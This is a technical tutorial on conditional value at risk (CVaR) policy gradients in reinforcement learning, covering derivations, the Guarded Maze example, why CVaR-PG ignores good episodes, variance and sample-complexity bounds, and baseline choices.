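# CVaR policy gradients: why they learn only from the worst episodes, and how to make them sample-efficient

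## What it means to train a policy for its worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst few percent of cases. It comes from finance, where *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gave a practical method for choosing portfolios that keep the average loss in those cases low. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, CVaR is a training target for systems whose rare failures matter more than their typical performance. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) gives driving, robotic surgery and finance as examples. The most popular way to train for CVaR is to modify the policy gradient, a standard learning method, so that it learns only from the worst episodes, which makes learning slow and can stop it altogether.

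### The ordinary policy gradient

A policy assigns a probability to each available action, given the current state of the environment. One complete run of the policy is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return, R. Higher returns are better, so the risk is in the low end of the distribution of returns.

The policy has adjustable parameters, theta, which are usually the weights of a neural network. Risk-neutral training looks for the theta that maximises the average return over all episodes, J = E[R]. Theta does not appear in the return of any particular episode. It only changes how often each kind of episode happens, so the derivative has to act on the probabilities. Since the gradient of a probability P equals P times the gradient of log P, the result is again an average over episodes:

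∇J = E[ R × ∇ log P(episode) ]

The probability of an episode is a long product: the chance of the starting state, the chance of each response by the environment, and the policy's own probability for each action. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms that belong to the environment drop out because they do not contain theta. What remains is the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the episode's actions:

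score = sum over steps t of ∇ log π(action at t | state at t)

The learner therefore needs no model of its environment. It runs a batch of N episodes, multiplies each episode's score by its return, averages the products and moves theta a small step in the direction of that average.

Suppose an agent can move left, right, up or down, has one adjustable preference per move, and currently gives each move a probability of one quarter. If it goes up, the score for that step is +0.75 on the preference for "up" and −0.25 on each of the other three. The step then contributes +7.5 to the gradient for "up" if the episode's return is 10, and −24 if the return is −32.

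The four numbers in that score add up to zero, but a different cancellation matters more. Averaged over the actions that the policy might take, the score itself is zero, because the probabilities must always sum to one. Any constant b can therefore come off the return without changing the expected gradient:

∇J = E[ (R − b) × score ]

The constant b is a baseline, usually used to reduce noise. If all returns lie between 100 and 110, without a baseline every episode pushes up the probability of the actions the agent tried, and it takes many episodes to separate the better actions from the worse ones. With b = 105, the better episodes push these probabilities up and the worse ones push them down from the start. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015) point out in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* that b can't be chosen freely for CVaR, because the CVaR gradient formula requires one specific baseline,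 the quantile.

### The quantile and the average below it

Choose a risk level alpha, for example 0.05. The alpha-quantile, q, is the return that a fraction alpha of episodes fall at or below. Formally it is the smallest x for which P(R ≤ x) is at least alpha. In finance the same number goes by the name of value at risk, or VaR. CVaR is the average return of the episodes at or below it:

CVaR = E[ R | R ≤ q ]

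At alpha = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average return, so the objective is risk-neutral. Work on reinforcement learning often uses values of alpha between 0.01 and 0.05. In a batch of 400 episodes with alpha = 0.05, the 20th-lowest return estimates q, and the average of the 20 lowest returns estimates CVaR. The finance literature reverses this convention. Rockafellar and Uryasev work with losses, so their bad tail is the high end, and their probability level of 0.95 corresponds to an alpha of 0.05.

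CVaR averages the outcomes below the quantile instead of using the quantile itself (VaR), mainly because VaR does not depend on how bad those outcomes are. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, note that the largest loss can grow a great deal without changing VaR. VaR also lacks subadditivity, so the VaR of two portfolios together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, object that managing risk by VaR may therefore fail to encourage diversification. CVaR, in its general definition, is subadditive and takes into account the size of losses beyond the quantile.

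Sarykalin and colleagues report, however, that CVaR estimates are less statistically stable than VaR estimates, and that CVaR can do worse on new data if the model of the far tail is wrong. This is a concern for a policy that learns in a simulator, because the objective depends on the events that the simulator's designers had the least data about.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev form

The tail average has an equivalent form as a maximum over a single number y:

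CVaR = max over y of { y − E[(y − R)^+] / alpha }

Here (x)^+ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise, and y is a trial threshold. An episode that falls short of y contributes the size of its shortfall to the expectation, and all other episodes contribute nothing.

Raising y by a small amount e increases the first term by e. It also increases the amount subtracted by e × P(R < y)/alpha, because every episode already below the threshold now misses it by e more. The objective therefore rises while fewer than a fraction alpha of episodes lie below y and falls once more than that fraction do, so the maximum is at y = q. At that value, the average miss over all episodes is alpha × (q − CVaR). Dividing this by alpha and subtracting the result from q gives CVaR.

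Rockafellar and Uryasev proved the result for losses, with a minimum in place of the maximum. They used it to compute CVaR without first finding the quantile, because optimising over y gives both CVaR and VaR. For a portfolio, one can optimise the holdings and y together in a single convex problem, which reduces to linear programming on sampled data.

Only part of this convenience carries over to reinforcement learning. As Tamar and colleagues explain, an investor's choice of portfolio generally does not affect asset prices, so the random part stays fixed during optimisation. A policy's parameters change the distribution of outcomes, so the researchers needed a new gradient formula. For a fixed y, though, the expression is still a plain average over all episodes of a modified return, so the search for a policy becomes an ordinary risk-neutral problem. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR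 Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, trace several recent methods to this observation. Their own method starts by writing CVaR as the average of all the quantiles at levels between 0 and alpha.

### When many episodes tie

The formula E[R | R ≤ q] is correct when returns vary continuously, but in reinforcement learning they often do not. If an agent loses one point per step, for example, many episodes end with exactly the same return, and the formula can give a value far from the true CVaR.

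Suppose 3% of episodes return −60 and all the others return exactly −32. At alpha = 0.05 the quantile is −32, since only 3% of episodes lie below it. Every episode then satisfies R ≤ q, so the formula averages the entire distribution and gives −32.8. The worst 5% should consist of the 3% at −60 and another 2% of all episodes, taken from those tied at −32, for an average of (0.03 × −60 + 0.02 × −32)/0.05 = −48.8.

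Acerbi and Tasche give a definition that covers this case:

CVaR = { E[R × 1(R ≤ q)] + q × (alpha − P(R ≤ q)) } / alpha

The indicator 1(R ≤ q) is 1 for episodes at or below the quantile and 0 for the rest. The second term removes the part of the tied group that does not fit into the worst fraction alpha. In the example, this term is −32 × (0.05 − 1) = 30.4, and the total comes to −48.8, the correct value. Sarykalin and colleagues describe this as splitting an atom of probability. With six equally likely outcomes and alpha = 5/12, the tail holds two and a half outcomes, so the two worst each get a weight of 2/5 and the third-worst gets 1/5.

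The Rockafellar–Uryasev form needs no such repair. At y = −32 the average miss is 0.03 × 28 = 0.84, and −32 − 0.84/0.05 is again −48.8. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed continuous distributions in 1999 for simplicity, and their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers the general case. Whether returns are continuous or discrete, if the distribution has a gap at exactly the level alpha, every y in that gap is equally good. For example, if exactly 5% of episodes returned −60 and the rest −32, every y from −60 to −32 would give the same maximum.

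The corrected CVaR can also be estimated from a batch. Acerbi and Tasche show that the average of the lowest fraction alpha of a sample converges to it as the sample grows, even when the sample quantile does not converge. However, Tamar and colleagues assume continuous returns when they derive the CVaR gradient, and their gradient can be zero when all the returns in the tail are tied.

### Whole episodes, and constraints

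CVaR here means the CVaR of the whole episode's return, which the literature calls static CVaR. Dynamic CVaR is a different objective that applies the measure recursively at every step. Static CVaR can't be split into a separate CVaR problem for each step. Luo and Delage note that the best policy for it generally depends on the history of the episode, although much practical work looks only for policies that depend on the current state alone.

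Some applications maximise the average return while keeping CVaR above a set minimum. This constraint can be added to the objective with a penalty or a Lagrange multiplier, and optimising the result requires the same CVaR gradient.

### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues built the Guarded Maze, an 8 by 8 environment in which the route with the best average return differs from the route with the best CVaR. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter and moves one unit at a time, left, right, up or down, with some random error in each move. It observes only its own location. It earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32 points. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 160 steps.

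The short route to the goal crosses a guarded zone. In 20% of episodes, a guard is present and charges a toll drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The agent cannot tell beforehand whether it will meet a guard or how large the toll would be. A longer route avoids the zone.

The toll lowers the short path's average return by 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points per episode, but the extra steps on the detour would lower it by more. The trained risk-neutral agent took the short path and averaged about 4 points, so the steps account for about 16 − 6.4 − 4 = 5.6 points. Without the toll, the short path would return about 10.4 points.

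The tail is another matter. The chance that the toll exceeds an amount t is 0.2 × exp(−t/32). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives exp(−t/32) = 1/4, so the worst 5% of episodes begin at a toll of

t = 32 ln 4 = 44.4

For an exponential distribution, the average excess over any threshold equals the mean, which is 32 here. The average toll in the tail is therefore 44.4 + 32 = 76.4. The quantile is 10.4 − 44.4 = −34, and the CVaR is 10.4 − 76.4, or about −66.

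Maximizing over y gives the same answer. For the short path, setting the threshold to y = 10.4 − t turns the expression into 10.4 − t − 128 × exp(−t/32). This equals −68.7 at t = 32 and −70.9 at t = 64, and it reaches its maximum of −66.0 at t = 44.4.

Greenberg and colleagues measured −63 for the trained agent. The hand calculation is approximate because it uses the same length for every short-path episode and takes the step penalty from a rounded average, but sampling error probably explains more of the difference. Tolls in the tail have a standard deviation of 32, so even a test with 2,000 episodes, 100 of them in the tail, would give a CVaR estimate with a standard error of four or five points.

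There is a third thing an agent can do, which is to stay away from both the guard and the goal. It then loses the full 32 points in every episode. The same experiments produced trained agents that had settled into each of the three behaviours, with these returns:

| Behaviour | Average return | CVaR at alpha = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Short path through the guarded zone | 4 | −63 |
| Long path around it | 2 | −7 |
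| Never reaching the goal | −32 | −32 |

The short path has a slightly higher average return than the long path, and never reaching the goal has a much lower one. The long path has by far the highest CVaR, and the short path has the lowest. An agent that takes the short path can therefore raise its CVaR from −63 to −32 just by learning to avoid the guard and never reaching the goal.

The ranking of the three policies by CVaR depends on alpha. If we ignore variation in path length, the CVaR of the short path is 10.4 − 6.4/alpha for any alpha of 0.2 or more, because the tail then contains every episode with a guard. On this estimate, the long path, worth about 2, has a higher CVaR than the short one when alpha is below roughly three quarters. Never reaching the goal has a higher CVaR than the short path only when alpha is below about 0.14. At the usual setting of 0.05, both alternatives therefore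 beat the short path, though only the long path is a good policy.

The limit of 32 on step costs is a major reason for this. Without it, an agent that wandered for all 160 steps would score −160, well below the short path's CVaR. *Return Capping* (2025) points out that the limit makes a learner aiming for CVaR less likely to settle on the short path, and its experiments remove the limit. The experiments also use two versions of the maze, with different state spaces and toll distributions, so Guarded Maze returns are not directly comparable across papers.

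## How the CVaR gradient is derived, and why good episodes drop out

In the ordinary policy gradient, theta affects only how often each episode happens. With CVaR, theta also affects which episodes count, because changing the policy moves the quantile q, and some episodes then enter or leave the worst fraction alpha. Tamar and colleagues found a formula for the gradient that correctly includes this effect, and Luo and Delage still treated the resulting estimator as standard in 2026. Tamar and colleagues called the method GCVaR, but later researchers usually call it CVaR-PG.

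### Differentiating an average with a moving edge

Assume that returns vary continuously between −b and b, and let f(r) be their probability density under the current policy. The tail runs from −b up to q and contains a fraction alpha of all episodes:

∫ f(r) dr = alpha, for r from −b to q

CVaR is the average return over the same range, so

alpha × CVaR = ∫ r f(r) dr, for r from −b to q

Both f and q depend on theta. The Leibniz rule, which covers integrals whose limits move, gives one term for each:

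alpha × ∇CVaR = ∫ r ∇f(r) dr + q f(q) ∇q

The first term describes how episodes inside the tail become more or less likely. The second describes how the tail's edge moves by ∇q, adding or removing a thin slice of episodes that all return q.

The edge term is a problem for a learner, which knows neither f(q) nor ∇q. However, the tail contains a fraction alpha of episodes whatever the policy is, so the derivative of its mass must be zero:

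0 = ∫ ∇f(r) dr + f(q) ∇q

The product f(q) ∇q therefore equals −∫ ∇f(r) dr. Putting this into the previous equation removes the edge term and leaves a subtraction in its place:

alpha × ∇CVaR = ∫ (r − q) ∇f(r) dr

Finally, ∇f equals f times ∇ log f, and f/alpha is the density of returns within the tail. The integral is then an average over the worst episodes:

∇CVaR = E[ ∇ log f(R) × (R − q) | R ≤ q ]

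The CVaR gradient needs no density estimate because f(q) cancels. In *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) use the same mass equation to derive the gradient of the quantile itself, where f(q) stays in the denominator. To train on the distance between two quantiles, they therefore had to estimate the density from samples, and they warn that the accuracy of this estimate depends heavily on the sample size.

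We can also see the result without calculus. Suppose a change in the policy moves a small probability e from episodes with some return r below q to episodes above q. The tail must still contain a fraction alpha, so episodes from just above its old edge, which return about q, replace the ones that left. The tail average therefore rises by about e × (q − r)/alpha. On the short path of the Guarded Maze, where q is about −34 at alpha = 0.05, moving 0.1% of probability away from episodes that return −94 raises CVaR by about 0.001 × 60/0.05 = 1.2 points. The gain is the same whether that probability goes to episodes that return −30 or 10.

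### From returns to episodes

The formula still contains the density of returns, which depends on the environment and is usually impossible to calculate. The score is easy to calculate, and it can take the place of ∇ log f. Many different episodes can end with the same return r, and the relative change in f(r) is the average of their scores. They also share the same value of r − q, so averaging first and multiplying afterwards gives the same result as multiplying each score separately:

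∇CVaR = E[ score × (R − q) | R ≤ q ]

Tamar and colleagues prove this step more carefully. They split an episode into a discrete part, the states and actions, and a continuous part, the rewards. For each sequence of states and actions, the tail is a region in the space of possible rewards, and they apply a multidimensional Leibniz rule to the integral over that region. Only the part of the region's boundary where the return equals q can move with theta, so the edge term cancels as before.

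### Other routes to the same formula

The Rockafellar–Uryasev form gives the same result faster. For a fixed threshold y, its ordinary policy gradient is

−E[ (y − R)^+ × score ] / alpha

Setting y = q gives the formula above. Although q changes with theta, this adds nothing to the gradient, because q maximizes the expression over y, so the derivative with respect to y is zero there.

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) builds an algorithm on this form. The algorithm learns the threshold y as a separate parameter alongside the policy. In terms of returns, y goes up when less than a fraction alpha of the batch lies at or below it, and down when more does. Because the problem has a CVaR constraint, the algorithm also learns a Lagrange multiplier. The threshold has the largest step size, the policy a smaller one and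 the multiplier the smallest, so the faster quantities can be treated as already settled when the slower ones are updated. Under these conditions, the paper proves convergence to a locally optimal policy. The algorithm has three step sizes to tune, whereas CVaR-PG has one.

A third proof defines CVaR as the lowest average return an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of episodes. The adversary can multiply any episode's probability by up to 1/alpha, as long as the probabilities still sum to one, so its best choice is to put the maximum weight on the worst episodes. Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, differentiate this problem with the envelope theorem, which lets them ignore how the adversary's choice responds to a small change in theta. The quantile appears as the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint that probabilities sum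 to one.

They point out that this proof is simpler and also covers discrete outcomes. When discrete outcomes produce tied returns, however, less than a fraction alpha of episodes may lie strictly below q, so the correct version is the one with (q − R)^+ and the factor 1/alpha. For example, if 3% of episodes return −60 and the rest return −32, averaging over the episodes below q at alpha = 0.05 would make the gradient too large by a factor of 5/3. Discrete outcomes can also make the quantile non-unique, in which case CVaR can have a kink and no single gradient.

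### The algorithm

To turn the formula into a learning rule, Tamar and colleagues replace the average with a batch average and q with an estimate from the same batch. One update of the policy goes as follows:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy, and record the return and the score of each.
2. Sort the returns from worst to best. Round alpha × N up to a whole number, and take the return with that rank as the estimate of q.
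3. Give each episode at or below the estimate a weight of (R − q)/(alpha × N), and every other episode a weight of zero.
4. Multiply each score by its weight, add up the results, and move theta a small step in that direction.

In a batch of ten episodes with alpha = 0.3, alpha × N is 3, so the third-worst return, −10, is the estimate of q. The worst episode, with a return of −40, gets a weight of (−40 + 10)/3 = −10, and the second-worst, with a return of −22, gets (−22 + 10)/3 = −4. The table compares these weights with those of a risk-neutral policy gradient, which subtracts the batch's average return of −4 from each return and divides by 10.

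| Return | CVaR-PG weight | Risk-neutral weight |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | −10 | −3.6 |
| −22 | −4 | −1.8 |
| −10 | 0 | −0.6 |
| −6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0 | 2.0 |

Although alpha is 0.3, only two of the ten episodes affect the policy, because the episode at the quantile is in the tail but always has zero weight. In a batch of 400 with alpha = 0.05, at most 19 episodes have an effect. In a batch of 20 with the same alpha, the estimated quantile is the worst return, so every weight is zero and the policy can't change. This version of the algorithm therefore needs more than 1/alpha episodes in a batch to learn anything.

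### Why good episodes have no effect

In CVaR-PG, an episode below the estimated quantile q gets a negative weight, because R − q is negative, and every other episode gets a weight of zero. Each update therefore makes the actions of the worst episodes less likely and never directly reinforces the actions of a successful one. Raising the best return in the table from 16 to 1,600 would not change the update.

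Other actions do become more likely, but only because probabilities must sum to one. Consider again the agent with four moves, each with a probability of one quarter, and suppose that every episode in the table lasted a single step. The agent went up in the episode that returned −40 and left in the one that returned −22. Going up has a score of 0.75 on the preference for "up" and −0.25 on the other three. Multiplied by −10, this becomes −7.5 for "up" and +2.5 for each of the others. The second episode adds −3 for "left" and +1 for each of the others. In total:

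- up: −7.5 + 1 = −6.5
- left: 2.5 − 3 = −0.5
- right: 2.5 + 1 = 3.5
- down: 2.5 + 1 = 3.5

Suppose the agent went right in the two best episodes and down in the one that returned −10. The CVaR update still favours the two moves equally. A risk-neutral update would favour going right, because it gives weights of 1.6 and 2.0 to the episodes that went right and −0.6 to the one that went down.

A larger batch would solve part of this problem. Call the amount by which an episode misses q its shortfall, and count it as zero for episodes above q. In a one-step problem, the expected gradient for a move is

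probability of the move × (average shortfall of all moves − average shortfall after this move) / alpha

With enough episodes, training will therefore shift probability from a move that sometimes leads to a return below q to one that never does. But two moves that never lead to a return below q get the same value in the bracket, even if one always returns −9 and the other always returns 16.

CVaR-PG ignores good episodes partly because of its objective. CVaR does not depend on how far above the quantile a good episode lands, so raising good returns from 12 to 16 would not improve it. But ignoring these episodes also discards information about how to avoid the tail. An episode that reached the goal by a safe route shows which actions work, and repeating those actions would make disasters less likely. CVaR-PG can find that route only by making everything else less likely.

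Learning from only the worst episodes can be enough, because the quantile rises as the worst outcomes become rarer, and episodes that used to have zero weight begin to count as bad. Once returns of −40 and −22 have mostly gone, going down and getting −10 will have a negative weight, and going right will become more likely relative to it. Greenberg and colleagues call the weakness of this process "blindness to success". Learning can stop entirely if all the returns in the tail are the same.

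A small alpha also means throwing away most of the data, as Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*. At alpha = 0.05, at most five episodes in a batch of 100 contribute to the gradient, and with so few the estimate is noisy.

### Why the quantile has to come off

Applying an ordinary policy gradient to the worst episodes alone does not reliably improve their average return, because it weights them by R instead of R − q. Leaving out q would be harmless in risk-neutral training, because the score averages to zero over all episodes, but it generally does not average to zero over the worst ones.

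Adding 100 to every return shows what goes wrong. The change makes no difference to which policy is best, and it raises the CVaR of every policy by exactly 100, so the gradient should not change. With the quantile subtracted, it doesn't, because q rises by 100 as well. Without the subtraction, the weights of the three worst episodes change sign:

| Original return | R − q | R | R after adding 100 |
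|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −10 | −13.3 | 20 |
| −22 | −4 | −7.3 | 26 |
| −10 | 0 | −3.3 | 30 |

In the last column, the learner reinforces the three worst episodes in the batch, so the policy would learn to produce more bad episodes. The seven better episodes still have no effect.

The expected error is q × E[score | R ≤ q]. The average score in the tail measures how quickly the share of episodes below a threshold changes with theta, with the threshold fixed at the current value of q. If q is positive, the error pushes the policy towards having more episodes below that threshold. If q is negative, it pushes towards having fewer, which looks more reasonable but is still not the CVaR gradient. When returns are far below zero, the error dominates and the learner mostly raises the quantile, so it optimises VaR instead of CVaR. A naive implementation might therefore appear to work in a task where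 all rewards are penalties, then fail when someone adds a bonus for finishing.

More data does not remove this error. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which it can be as large as one likes. Let the return have a normal distribution with mean theta and a standard deviation of 1, and let alpha be 0.5. Raising theta moves the whole distribution up, so the true CVaR gradient is always 1. The quantile is theta and the score is R − theta, so the gradient without the baseline is

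1 − theta × √(2/π)

This becomes negative once theta is above about 1.25. At theta = 100 it is about −79. (The paper's appendix has a plus sign in place of the minus, which puts the reversal at negative values of theta, but the conclusion is the same.)

### What the theory guarantees

Tamar and colleagues prove that, with the quantile subtracted, the estimate is consistent, meaning it converges to the true CVaR gradient as the batch grows. Their proof splits the estimate into three parts. The first uses the true quantile and converges by the law of large numbers. The second contains the episodes that fall between the true and estimated quantiles, which are wrongly included or excluded. Their share of the batch shrinks to zero. The third is the error in the subtracted quantile times an average of scores, and it vanishes because the sample quantile converges.

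The gradient estimate from a finite batch is biased because the same episodes determine both the quantile and the gradient. For a batch of N episodes, the bias is at most of order N^(−1/2), so quadrupling the batch size halves the bound. Most of the bound comes from the third part of the proof. An error in the quantile hardly affects an estimate of CVaR itself. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* explains that the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression is flat around the quantile, so the error has only a second-order effect.

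The 2026 paper works with costs, but the same argument applies to returns. An error in the quantile changes the gradient estimate in direct proportion.

The error in the estimated quantile can be large. Its standard deviation is roughly √(alpha(1 − alpha)/N) divided by the density of returns at q. On the short path of the Guarded Maze, the density at the 5% quantile is about 0.0016 per point, because large tolls are rare and widely spread. With 400 episodes, the estimate is off by about seven points in a typical batch, compared with an average shortfall of 32 points in the tail. The bias may well be much smaller, because the proof adds up absolute errors, while in practice overestimates and underestimates partly cancel.

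The third result is that the policy converges to a local optimum of CVaR if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the bias shrinks along with them. One can't expect a global optimum, because CVaR is generally not a concave function of the policy's parameters. The theorem also requires theta to be kept within a bounded region and the batch size to grow without limit. The growth can be slow. Tamar and colleagues suggest a step size of 1/i and a batch of (log i)^4 episodes at update i, which comes to about 2,300 episodes at the thousandth update and 36,000 at the millionth. Their experiment used a fixed batch size, which is usual in practice but not strictly covered by the theorem.

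All three results assume that returns and scores are bounded and that the quantile and CVaR change smoothly with theta. Scores are bounded for common softmax policies if episodes have a limited length. The bound on the bias also requires the density of returns to be continuous and above zero at q, since otherwise a small sampling error could move the estimated quantile a long way. Luo and colleagues restated the consistency and bias results in 2025 under much the same conditions.

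The most doubtful assumption is that returns are continuous. Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not specifically cover discrete rewards, and suggest adding a little smooth noise to the total reward. They think the issue matters little in practice, because the rewards in their own experiment were discrete and caused no trouble. Adding noise does satisfy the theorem's assumption, but if all the returns in the tail are equal, the resulting weights are no larger than the noise. Greenberg and colleagues object that the assumption hides a real failure, in which the gradient is zero even though the batch already contains better episodes.

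## How noisy the estimate is, and what a baseline can do

Even when returns are continuous and the theory applies, the CVaR-PG gradient estimate is very noisy at ordinary batch sizes. With 400 episodes and alpha = 0.01, only four episodes are in the tail. The one at the quantile has zero weight, so the other three determine the whole update.

### How the noise grows as alpha shrinks

Suppose for now that the learner knows q exactly, and let X be an episode's score times R − q. Each tail episode adds X/(alpha × N) to the estimate, and every other episode adds nothing. An episode is in the tail with probability alpha, so the variance of the estimate, summed over all parameters, is

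Var = { E[ |X|² | R ≤ q ] / alpha − |∇CVaR|² } / N

If scores and shortfalls in the tail stay about the same size as alpha falls, the first term dominates and the variance grows as 1/(alpha × N). Going from alpha = 0.05 to 0.01 then takes five times as many episodes for the same accuracy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* proves that the variance divided by the squared length of the true gradient is of order 1/(alpha × N), assuming that the mean square of the tail terms stays within a fixed multiple of their squared mean. Greenberg and colleagues say that sample efficiency falls by a factor of 1/alpha, and that sampling directly from the tail would recover this loss.

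Tamar and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Tetris, with alpha = 0.01 and batches of 200 games. The tail held two games, one of which set the quantile, so each update depended on one game at most. Changing the sampling distribution to produce more bad games made learning more than twice as fast.

On the short path of the Guarded Maze, the average shortfall in the tail is 32 points for any alpha below 0.2, because tolls follow an exponential distribution. The average of three such shortfalls has a standard deviation of 32/√3, which is 58% of its mean. With the 19 episodes that count at alpha = 0.05, the standard deviation is 23% of the mean. The scores also vary because actions are chosen at random, which adds more noise.

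The quantile estimate is also noisy. With four tail episodes, it is typically off by about 16 points, half the average shortfall. Much of this error can cancel because CVaR-PG measures each shortfall from a quantile estimated using the same bad episodes. The cancellation is complete if the tail is exponential and scores do not depend on the size of the toll, because shortfalls then have the same distribution wherever the threshold is placed.

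The remaining error is in the length of the step. The three shortfalls add up to 96 on average, but CVaR-PG divides by four, which gives 24 instead of 32. The average update therefore points in the right direction but is a quarter too short, or 5% too short with 20 tail episodes. For tails of other shapes, the cancellation is only partial.

### Could a better algorithm avoid the cost?

In the worst case, every algorithm needs more episodes to learn well as alpha shrinks. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) first study multi-armed bandits, one-step problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among A options with unknown payoffs. They measure regret, the gap between the best available CVaR and the CVaR of the chosen option, added up over K episodes. For every algorithm, there is a bandit on which the expected regret is at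 least a constant times √(AK/alpha). The corresponding bound for average payoffs is √(AK).

Their proof uses options that pay either 1 or 0. If an option fails in exactly a fraction alpha of episodes, its worst fraction alpha consists entirely of failures and its CVaR is 0. If another option fails slightly less often, in a fraction alpha − e, some successes enter the tail and its CVaR is e/alpha. A CVaR gap of g therefore corresponds to a difference of only alpha × g in the failure rate. An estimated failure rate has a standard error of about √(alpha/n) after n episodes, which shrinks to alpha × g when

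n = 1 / (alpha × g²)

At alpha = 0.05, a CVaR gap of 0.2 is the difference between failure rates of 5% and 4%, and the standard error of the estimated rate falls to that one percentage point after about 475 episodes. At alpha = 0.01, the same gap is the difference between 1% and 0.8%, and the standard error takes about 2,475 episodes to fall to 0.2 percentage points.

This learner sees every payoff and can use the successes as well as the failures. The factor 1/alpha arises because failures are rare, whether or not an algorithm discards good episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) converts between regret and sample bounds in the same way, with an extra factor of √(1/alpha) in regret corresponding to an extra factor of 1/alpha in the number of samples.

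Wang and colleagues extend the bound to multi-step problems by building a tree in which only the last step gives a reward. Each path through the tree acts as one option in a very large bandit. With S states, A actions per state and returns between 0 and 1, the regret is at least a constant times √(SAK/alpha).

They also give algorithms that nearly reach these limits. Their bandit algorithm does so for any payoff distribution, up to logarithmic factors. For tabular problems, which have few enough states to list, they could prove the matching rate only if returns have a density with a positive lower bound. Without that condition, their guarantee had 1/alpha in place of √(1/alpha). Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removed the condition without changing the algorithm. The key step bounds the average shortfall below the threshold instead of the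 probability of landing below it. Many episodes may tie exactly at the threshold, but their shortfall is zero, so they add nothing to the average.

Chen's result still has terms that grow as 1/alpha, and these can outweigh the leading term until K exceeds roughly S²A²H⁴/alpha², where H is the number of steps. For a problem the size of the Guarded Maze, with 64 cells, four moves, 160 steps and alpha = 0.05, this is more than 10^16 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result also assumes that the learner already knows the reward distribution for each state and action and has to learn only the transition probabilities.

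All these bounds assume that the learner runs complete episodes in the real environment and controls only its own actions. They also hold for any distribution of returns. A learner with more control or knowledge can do better. In a simulator, for example, it may be able to choose the conditions of each episode and so produce more bad episodes.

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) covers processes whose parts can be queried separately. A small pilot run estimates how strongly the uncertainty in each part affects CVaR, and the remaining queries go to the parts that matter most. Under the paper's conditions, the error approaches that of the best possible allocation, even counting the queries used in the pilot. The method estimates the CVaR of a fixed policy and does not train one.

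Knowing the shape of the tail can also reduce the number of samples needed. *Optimizing tail risks using an importance sampling based extrapolation for heavy-tailed objectives* (2020) estimates the CVaR gradient at a moderate level and extrapolates it to an extreme one. Estimating it for the worst 10% and extrapolating to the worst 1% should cut the number of samples by a factor of ten. This depends on the far tail following the same pattern as the milder one, which is hard to check with few extreme samples.

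A third option is to change the objective. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* proposes Canary, a method for keeping the probability of excessive cost below a limit. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds that probability using only the mean and variance of the cost. Every episode with a nonzero cost contributes to these two numbers, so the relative noise does not grow as the permitted probability shrinks. The method is cautious, however. On a simulated four-legged robot with a limit of 2%, Canary exceeded the permitted cost in 0.2% of episodes and averaged a reward of 81. A method with a CVaR constraint averaged 123 but exceeded the permitted cost in 3.8% of episodes.

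### Discarding good episodes is a choice of baseline

The lower bounds explain why learning about a rare tail takes many samples, but not why CVaR-PG should give most episodes a weight of zero. The CVaR gradient does not require those zero weights.

For a fixed threshold q, the Rockafellar–Uryasev form gives the gradient as −E[(q − R)^+ × score]/alpha. The shortfall (q − R)^+ is the same number as q − min(R, q), so

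∇CVaR = E[ (min(R, q) − q) × score ] / alpha

This is an average over all episodes, where the score averages to zero, so the q outside the minimum can be any constant b:

∇CVaR = E[ (min(R, q) − b) × score ] / alpha

The CVaR gradient is thus 1/alpha times the ordinary policy gradient for the return capped at the quantile q. CVaR-PG uses the baseline b = q. Every episode above the quantile has a capped return of q, so subtracting the baseline leaves zero. With any other baseline, these episodes also contribute to the gradient estimate.

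The quantile q is still the only valid baseline in Tamar and colleagues' formula, which averages over only the worst episodes. In the capped form, the cap must be q, but any constant can be subtracted afterwards.

The batch of ten episodes with alpha = 0.3 shows the difference. Its estimated quantile is −10, so the capped returns are −40, −22 and eight times −10, with an average of −14.2. Using that average as b gives these weights:

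| Return | Capped return | Weight with b = q | Weight with b = −14.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −40 | −10 | −8.6 |
| −22 | −22 | −4 | −2.6 |
| −10 | −10 | 0 | 1.4 |
| −6 to 16 (seven episodes) | −10 | 0 | 1.4 |

The update now reinforces the actions of the eight better episodes directly, but it reinforces them all equally, so an episode that returned 16 has no more influence than one that returned −10. The two columns give the same gradient in expectation and differ only in noise.

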